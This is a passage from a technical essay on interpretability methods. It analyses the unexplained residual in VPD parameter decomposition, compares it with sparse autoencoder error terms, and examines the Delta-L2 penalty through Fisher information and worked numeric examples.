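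The construction works for any residual. Singular value decomposition splits a residual of rank $k$ into $k$ rank-one matrices, and each of these could be a subcomponent with causal importance 0 on every input. The new residual would be zero, and each input would have the same active parts as before. VPD's language model had room for many such subcomponents, since about 29,000 of the 38,912 provided were not alive at the end of training. The penalties also favor this split, because a subcomponent that is never important adds nothing to either importance penalty, while moving weights out of the residual can reduce the Delta-L2 penalty.

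A better measure of what remains unexplained would therefore subtract only the subcomponents that are alive:

$$\Delta_{\text{eff}} = W - \sum_{c\ \text{alive}} U_cV_c^\top = \Delta + \sum_{c\ \text{not alive}} U_cV_c^\top.$$

Suppose the subcomponents $0.9A$ and $B$ are joined by a third, $0.1A$, that never counts as important. The formal residual is now zero, but $\Delta_{\text{eff}}$ is still $0.1A$. On the input $(2, 1)$, deleting the third subcomponent changes the output from $(12, 6)$ to $(10.8, 5.6)$. If training allows an error of that size, the third subcomponent can remain separate from the first.

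Still, the move makes the test stricter because each subcomponent has its own mask, so the adversary can remove some and keep others. If two effects cancelled inside the residual, the adversary could now remove just one of them and change the output. The weights that collect in subcomponents that are never important should therefore have little effect on the output under the mask combinations tried during training, and some may have no effect at all. But these subcomponents could hold rare behaviours and backup mechanisms just as easily as the residual could.

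### Error terms in activation-based methods

Methods that decompose activations also leave something over. A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where the $v_i$ are learned directions, called features, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of each feature on this input, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example, the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me". An autoencoder might split the activations there into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports. Anything else that the activations contain ends up in $\varepsilon(x)$.

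Researchers often add this error back when they put autoencoders into a model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* explains that the small errors of many autoencoders otherwise accumulate until the model barely works. With the error added back, each autoencoder returns exactly the vector it received. But information can then pass through the error without appearing in any feature. Researchers also have less reason to build a good autoencoder, because the error makes up for whatever a bad one misses. In the extreme case, every feature is inactive, $b$ is zero and $\varepsilon(x) = x$, so the outputs match the original model's even though the features explain nothing. This is the same degenerate case as a residual component that is always on.

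In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated the errors as parts of a circuit alongside the features. In Pythia-70M, the small language model they studied, the errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. In one task, the model had to choose between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". Across this and three similar tasks, fewer than 100 features and errors were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

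The errors were necessary but not sufficient for the model's performance. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those in attention and MLP outputs did less damage. (The residual stream is the running total of activations to which each layer adds its output. It is unrelated to a residual component.) Removing a few important parts of the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error left in place.

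A forum post, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, studies the same kind of task more closely in a larger model, Gemma-2 2B. Removing the residual-stream errors again destroyed the model's performance, but restoring a small group of features in the later middle layers fully recovered it. The most influential error, in layer 17, fed directly into a feature for plural subjects in layer 18, and the errors mattered much less after that. The post suggests the errors may contain features the model is still building over several layers. If so, the unexplained part contained a step of the computation under study. The results are preliminary, and a separate attempt to find features in the errors was inconclusive.

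The errors also have structure that one can find without choosing a task. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the errors from the original activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, which would be impossible if the errors were random noise unrelated to the activations. Linear maps fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000 explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained.

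Larger autoencoders had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that no linear map could predict stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, provided the number of active features was similar. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on this part, they reconstructed it poorly and produced less interpretable features. It still contributed to the increase in the model's cross-entropy loss in proportion to its size. Some of what an autoencoder misses may therefore not be features that a larger dictionary would find.

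Eliminating the error would not settle which features are correct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for activations that all lie along one direction $v$, so that $x = av$. Take a direction $u$ at right angles to $v$ and define two features, both of length 1:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u.$$

At $\theta = 60°$, the two features add up to exactly $v$, so an autoencoder that activates both at strength $a$ has no error for positive $a$. Removing one feature produces an error as long as the activation itself, because the two components along $u$ no longer cancel. Other angles also allow perfect reconstruction, so infinitely many autoencoders have zero error, and the features of two such autoencoders can be almost at right angles to each other. A zero residual therefore doesn't identify the features, and the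 same is true for parameter components.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Adding errors back is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does so when it tests circuits made of autoencoder features. According to the forum post on error terms, Anthropic, an AI company, does something similar when it replaces a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, adding error terms so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. These errors often have a considerable influence, according to the post, especially on complex, rare or unusual prompts.

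If researchers always add a sparse autoencoder's error back, it is like a VPD residual with its mask fixed at 1. Both make a decomposition exact by definition, and both can contain anything the named parts leave out. But VPD trains the network to work without its residual, while a standard sparse autoencoder is only trained to make its error small, which does not ensure that removing the error is harmless. Marks and colleagues caused damage by removing residual-stream errors, but this is not evidence that removing VPD's residual would do the same.

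The two leftovers are also different kinds of object. The error of an autoencoder or transcoder is a new vector at every position in every text, and calculating it requires the original model's activations. VPD's residual is a fixed matrix that multiplies the activations. The part of the autoencoder error that a linear map can predict also has this form, but the rest does not, so Engels and colleagues' findings about the rest do not carry over directly to VPD. All of VPD's leftover weights in the language model fit into 24 matrices, which makes them much easier to study than error vectors that differ at every position.

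Circuits with error terms are more informative than VPD in one respect, though, because they show where an explanation depends on something nobody understands. Marks and colleagues estimate how strongly each error affects the output, just as they do for features, and include the influential ones in the circuit. VPD's residual can't appear among the important parts of an explanation, however much the output depends on it, because its importance is zero by definition. Researchers could measure its effect separately by running each input with and without it and recording how much the output changes. To include the effect of leftover weights in ordinary subcomponents, they would have to remove $\Delta_{\text{eff}}$ instead.

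## How training tries to keep the residual unimportant

VPD puts two pressures on the residual component. During training, masks switch it partly or wholly off, so anything it contributes to the output shows up as an error. The Delta-L2 penalty also shrinks its entries directly. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a post by a Goodfire researcher, describes the residual as trained to be both small and causally irrelevant to the output, though a residual can have either property without the other.

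### Masking the residual

Because the residual's causal importance is fixed at 0, its mask $m_\Delta$ can take any value from 0 to 1. VPD draws it at random for the stochastic loss and sets it with the optimiser for the adversarial loss.

Substituting the definition of $\Delta$ into the masked matrix shows how this moves weights out of the residual:

$$W' = m_\Delta W + \sum_c (m_c - m_\Delta)\,U_cV_c^\top.$$

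An important subcomponent has $m_c = 1$, so its size affects the output in proportion to $1 - m_\Delta$. If the residual were fully present, a wrong size would cause no error for training to correct. In the earlier example, the subcomponents $0.9A$ and $B$ are both important on the input $(2, 1)$, where the output should be $(12, 6)$. With $m_\Delta = 0.5$ the output is $(11.4, 5.8)$, and with $m_\Delta = 0$ it is $(10.8, 5.6)$. Growing the first subcomponent from $0.9A$ to $A$ removes the error for every mask.

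Random masks are a fairly good test of a single residual. If removing the residual changes an output by $e$, and removing part of it changes the output proportionally, then the average squared change under a random mask is $e^2/3$. The residual also has only one mask, so there are no rare combinations of masks inside it for random sampling to miss.

Random masks are worse at testing all 24 residuals together. Running the subcomponents alone removes every residual completely, but random masks rarely come close to that. At each position, Bushnaq and colleagues draw a number from 1 to 24 and mask that many matrices, leaving the others with their original weights, including their residuals. Each matrix is therefore masked slightly more than half the time, and all 24 are masked together at only one position in 24. Even then, the average mask leaves half of each residual in place. Small effects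 that push the output in the same direction would still raise the loss, but damage that starts only when nearly all the residuals are gone would almost never appear.

The adversary can find that case, but slowly. Its learning rate is 0.01, so a steady push changes a mask by about 0.01 per update. At three updates per batch, it needs roughly 33 batches to take a residual from fully present to fully absent. This is fast enough if the residual holds something the model needs for most texts, because every batch then pushes the mask in the same direction and it should settle near 0. If the model needs it only for a rare kind of text, the mask may have any value when that text arrives, and three updates are unlikely to move it far.

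### The Delta-L2 penalty

The second pressure ignores outputs altogether. It is the mean squared entry of the residuals,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Delta-L2}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\sum_{i,j}\big(\Delta^l_{i,j}\big)^2,$$

which is the faithfulness loss that Bushnaq and colleagues used in SPD, with $N$ now about 28 million. In SPD the loss had to make the parts sum to the weights at all, whereas in VPD it only encourages the subcomponents to come close without the residual's help.

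In theory VPD shouldn't need the penalty. If the network gave its original output under every permitted mask, it would still do so with the residual removed, so the residual's size wouldn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues say they added the penalty because their reconstruction losses are not perfect in practice.

The penalty is therefore a backup for reducing errors that masking fails to remove. How well it works depends on how strongly a residual's size correlates with its effect.

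### A small residual can matter and a large one can be harmless

Consider the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose that two subcomponents hold the 2 and the 1, leaving only the 0.2 in the residual. On the input $(1, 1, 0.1)$, $W$ outputs $(2, 1, 0.02)$, and removing the residual changes this to $(2, 1, 0)$. Few later steps would notice the difference. On $(0, 0, 10)$, $W$ outputs $(0, 0, 2)$ and the subcomponents alone output nothing, so the residual supplies the whole output.

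The penalty depends only on the weights, so it is $0.04/9$, or about 0.004, in both cases. Suppose instead that the residual contains the 1 and that the second coordinate of every input is zero. Removing the residual then never changes the output, but the penalty is $1/9$, 25 times as large.

The first arrangement also has the lowest penalty when only two subcomponents are available. The closest approximation to a matrix at a given rank, measured by squared error, keeps the largest singular values and drops the smallest. Here it drops the 0.2, whatever the inputs are.

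The same limit applies to the query and key matrices of VPD's language model, which make up 8 of the 24 matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each of them 512 subcomponents, whose sum can have a rank of at most 512, but the matrices are 768 by 768. If one of them has full rank, its residual must have a rank of at least 256, however strongly training penalises it. The Delta-L2 penalty on its own would leave the 256 smallest singular directions in the residual, and only the reconstruction losses can penalise this when the inputs rely on some of those directions.

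Averaging over 28 million weights can also hide a concentrated residual. A mean squared entry of only one millionth corresponds to a total squared length of 28, which could all be in a single rank-one matrix of length 5.3. The penalty would be the same if the error were spread evenly over every weight in the network.

An experiment on the decomposed language model shows that one change to the weights can affect some inputs much more than others. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, the researcher trained a single number, the multiplier on a rank-one subcomponent in the last layer whose label mentioned only German. Reversing the subcomponent's sign pushed the model's German predictions to chance but raised its cross-entropy loss on English by less than 0.1. The model barely got worse at French and Spanish, but it did get worse at Italian. Someone testing only on English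 text could have concluded that this subcomponent hardly mattered, and the same would be true if its weights were in the residual.

### Measuring effect with the Fisher information

For small changes to the weights, one can write down exactly what the penalty leaves out. Let $\delta$ be the vector of weights that a mask removes. The KL divergence of the original model from the changed one is zero when $\delta = 0$, and it can't be negative anywhere else, so it has a minimum at $\delta = 0$ and no term proportional to $\delta$. The leading term is quadratic:

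$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every weight in the network. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y$ after text $x$, then

$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)^\top\big],$$

with $x$ taken from the data and $y$ from the model's own predictions. A diagonal entry measures how sensitive the predictions are to one weight. The other entries measure how far changes to two weights reinforce or offset each other. The Delta-L2 penalty has the same quadratic form but puts the identity matrix in place of $F$, so it treats every direction in parameter space as equally important.

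In the example, let the three outputs of $W$ be the means of normal distributions with variance 1. The KL divergence is then exactly half the squared change in the output. Removing the 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.0002 on $(1, 1, 0.1)$ and 2 on $(0, 0, 10)$. If each input occurs half the time, the Fisher information for that weight is the average of $0.1^2$ and $10^2$, about 50. The formula then gives $\tfrac12 \cdot 50 \cdot 0.04 = 1$, which is about the average of the two divergences.

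Weighting the error by the Fisher matrix $F$ also solves the symmetry problem from earlier, where a 10% error in an input weight produced different squared errors in two networks that compute the same function. The weighted errors are equal because the network with the larger squared error is less sensitive to changes in that weight.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a related expansion to justify their penalty on subcomponents that are important at many positions. They ask how precisely a subcomponent's weights must be stored, assuming that rounding them affects the output only where the subcomponent is important. They do not specify the leading power of the expansion. If it is 2, a subcomponent that is important at four times as many positions can have rounding errors only half as large. Errors left in the residual should follow the same rule, but the Delta-L2 penalty penalizes an error equally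 whether the model uses its direction constantly or once in a million tokens.

### What a small penalty guarantees

A small penalty does limit the damage to some extent. Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest eigenvalue of $F$, which is the greatest value that $\delta^\top F\,\delta$ can take for a change of length 1. A mask between 0 and 1 can only shrink the entries it removes, so $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ is at most the total squared length of the residuals, $N\mathcal{L}_{\text{Delta-L2}}$. Therefore

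$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,N\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{Delta-L2}}.$$

In the example, $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 50. With the 0.2 in the residual, the bound is 1, which matches the actual divergence because the residual lies almost exactly in the most sensitive direction. With the 1 in the residual instead, the bound is 25, but the actual divergence averages 0.25 over the same two inputs.

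In a large network the bound is probably much looser. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 directions in the language model's parameter space had an eigenvalue of 1 and the rest had 0. A residual pointing in a random direction would then typically do about 1/28,000 of the damage the bound allows. Masking should make the residual even safer than a random one, since it pushes weights out of the sensitive directions first. But a loose bound isn't reassuring, because we can't say how small the penalty has to be without knowing $\lambda_{\max}$.

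The bound limits only the average divergence over the data, so the divergence on a rare input can be far larger. If $(0, 0, 10)$ turned up once in 10,000 inputs, losing its entire output would add only 0.0002 to the average, no more than the other input contributes.

The quadratic formula can fail for larger changes. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9999 and one alternative the remaining 0.0001. Small changes in the logits barely affect these probabilities, so the Fisher information is tiny. If removing some weights lowered the right token's logit by 20 relative to the alternative, the formula would give a divergence of 0.02, but the true value is about 10.8.

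Finally, a mask rarely removes only the residual. Suppose removing the residual raises the loss by 0.01, and removing some unimportant subcomponents does the same. If both shift the output in the same way, removing them together raises the loss by 0.04. A residual that passes the test when everything else is in place may therefore still contribute to a failure when other parts are missing.

### The training recipe

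VPD starts with a short warm-up of 400 steps that trains on the penalty alone. The warm-up adjusts only the read and write vectors, to bring the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. Its learning rate is 0.001, 20 times the starting rate of the main run.

For a write vector $U_c$, the gradient of the penalty is $-\tfrac{2}{N}\,\Delta V_c$, so each warm-up step moves $U_c$ towards the residual's output for the read vector $V_c$. The warm-up can't find mechanisms this way, because the subcomponents' starting values determine how the missing weights are divided among them. The other losses have to rearrange the subcomponents afterwards. The warm-up probably helps because the main run then begins with subcomponents that together behave somewhat like the model. Without it, almost every mask on the residual would severely disrupt the output at first.

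In the main run, the penalty has a coefficient of 10 million, while the two reconstruction losses have 0.5 each. The penalty's coefficient is so much larger mostly because the penalty is averaged over the $N$ weights. Dividing 10 million by $N$ shows that each unit of total squared length in the residuals adds about 0.35 to the loss.

We can use this to estimate which pressure dominates. Take a residual of length $a$ in a direction where $F$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$. Removing it completely raises the reconstruction loss by $\tfrac12\lambda a^2$, and a random mask raises it by a third of that on average. If the adversary always removes it completely, the two reconstruction losses together add $\tfrac13\lambda a^2$ to the objective, or about half that after allowing for the matrices that VPD leaves unmasked. The penalty adds $0.35a^2$. By this rough calculation, masking is the stronger pressure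 where $\lambda$ exceeds about 2, and the penalty is stronger elsewhere. The penalty therefore matters most in directions to which the output is, on average, not very sensitive. These include directions that matter a lot on rare inputs, where a backstop is most useful.

For other models, Bushnaq and colleagues recommend starting with a low coefficient and raising it tenfold at a time until the unmasked reconstruction loss is negligible. That loss is the output error when every subcomponent has a mask of 1 and the residual is absent. They therefore judge whether the residual is small enough by its effect on the output, which is sensible because its size predicts that effect poorly. But the test covers only one combination of masks, so it can't reveal a residual that matters only when some subcomponents are also missing.

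In reported experiments with this language model and various toy models, results were not very sensitive to the coefficient. It is listed last among six settings that usually need adjusting, and can reportedly be set considerably too high without harm. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If the other losses pull weights into the residual with a constant force, a tenfold increase in the coefficient makes the residual ten times smaller and its effect on the output, which is quadratic, a hundred times smaller. Two or three tenfold increases should then be enough, since the residual would no longer have a visible effect. The query and key matrices are an exception, because their limited number of subcomponents sets a minimum size for the residual that no coefficient can lower.

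They also warn that too large a coefficient can impair optimisation, but don't say why. One likely reason is that they clip the gradients of the read and write vectors, scaling them down whenever their combined length exceeds 0.01. If the penalty accounted for nearly all of that length, clipping would shrink the gradients that separate one mechanism from another to almost nothing.

### Weighting the penalty by activations

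An obvious alternative is to penalise what the residual does to the activations that actually reach it. For one matrix, with $x$ as the incoming activations and $C = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, the penalty would be

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta\, C\, \Delta^\top\big).$$

In the example with two equally common inputs, leaving the 0.2 in the residual would now add 2 to the penalty, and leaving the 1 would add only 0.5. If the residual had to hold one of the three diagonal entries, the new penalty would be lowest for the 1, whereas the plain penalty is lowest for the 0.2. An entry that no input uses would add nothing to the new penalty.

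The activation-weighted penalty still captures only part of the Fisher information. If $h$ is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the matrix's output, then for a single position $\delta^\top F\,\delta$ equals $\mathbb{E}[(h^\top\Delta x)^2]$ when a mask removes all of $\Delta$. The plain penalty contains neither $x$ nor $h$. The activation-weighted one contains $x$ but not $h$, so it still penalizes changes that a later step discards. The extra loss on hidden activations that Bushnaq and colleagues tried in one run is similar to the activation-weighted penalty, since masking a residual changes the matrix's output by a fraction of $\Delta x$. But that loss also depends on everything else the masks remove, so the run provides little evidence about weighting the residual alone.

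Another method may already fit weights this way. *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, the code for a technique that replaces a weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, lists a variant labelled "zero data identity-Gram". A Gram matrix is a table of dot products, and the one computed from a set of activations equals $C$ up to a constant factor. The label therefore suggests that the usual version weights errors by activations, and that the variant uses the identity matrix instead, which gives plain squared error. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints* gives results for one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small, fitted with 16,384 tokens of data. Replacing the matrix raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 0.0009 when half the entries in the two factors were zero, and by 0.008 when three quarters were. Testing whether weighting helped would require comparing these figures with the identity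 variant's at the same sparsity.

One advantage of the plain penalty is that it doesn't depend on the data. For any input $x$, $\lVert\Delta x\rVert \le \lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, so a small residual can't change a matrix's output much unless the activations are large. An activation-weighted penalty gives no such bound in directions absent from the training activations. It would let weights accumulate in the residual there, and the model might need those weights on unfamiliar text. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $C$ would penalize the residual in every direction, but most heavily in those common in the data.

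Weighting by data requires choosing the inputs for which the residual should be unimportant. VPD uses the whole training distribution. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, look only for the components that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt or a large subtask. They add a high-rank catch-all component to handle everything else. The catch-all component has to matter on most inputs, so penalizing its size would work against its purpose.
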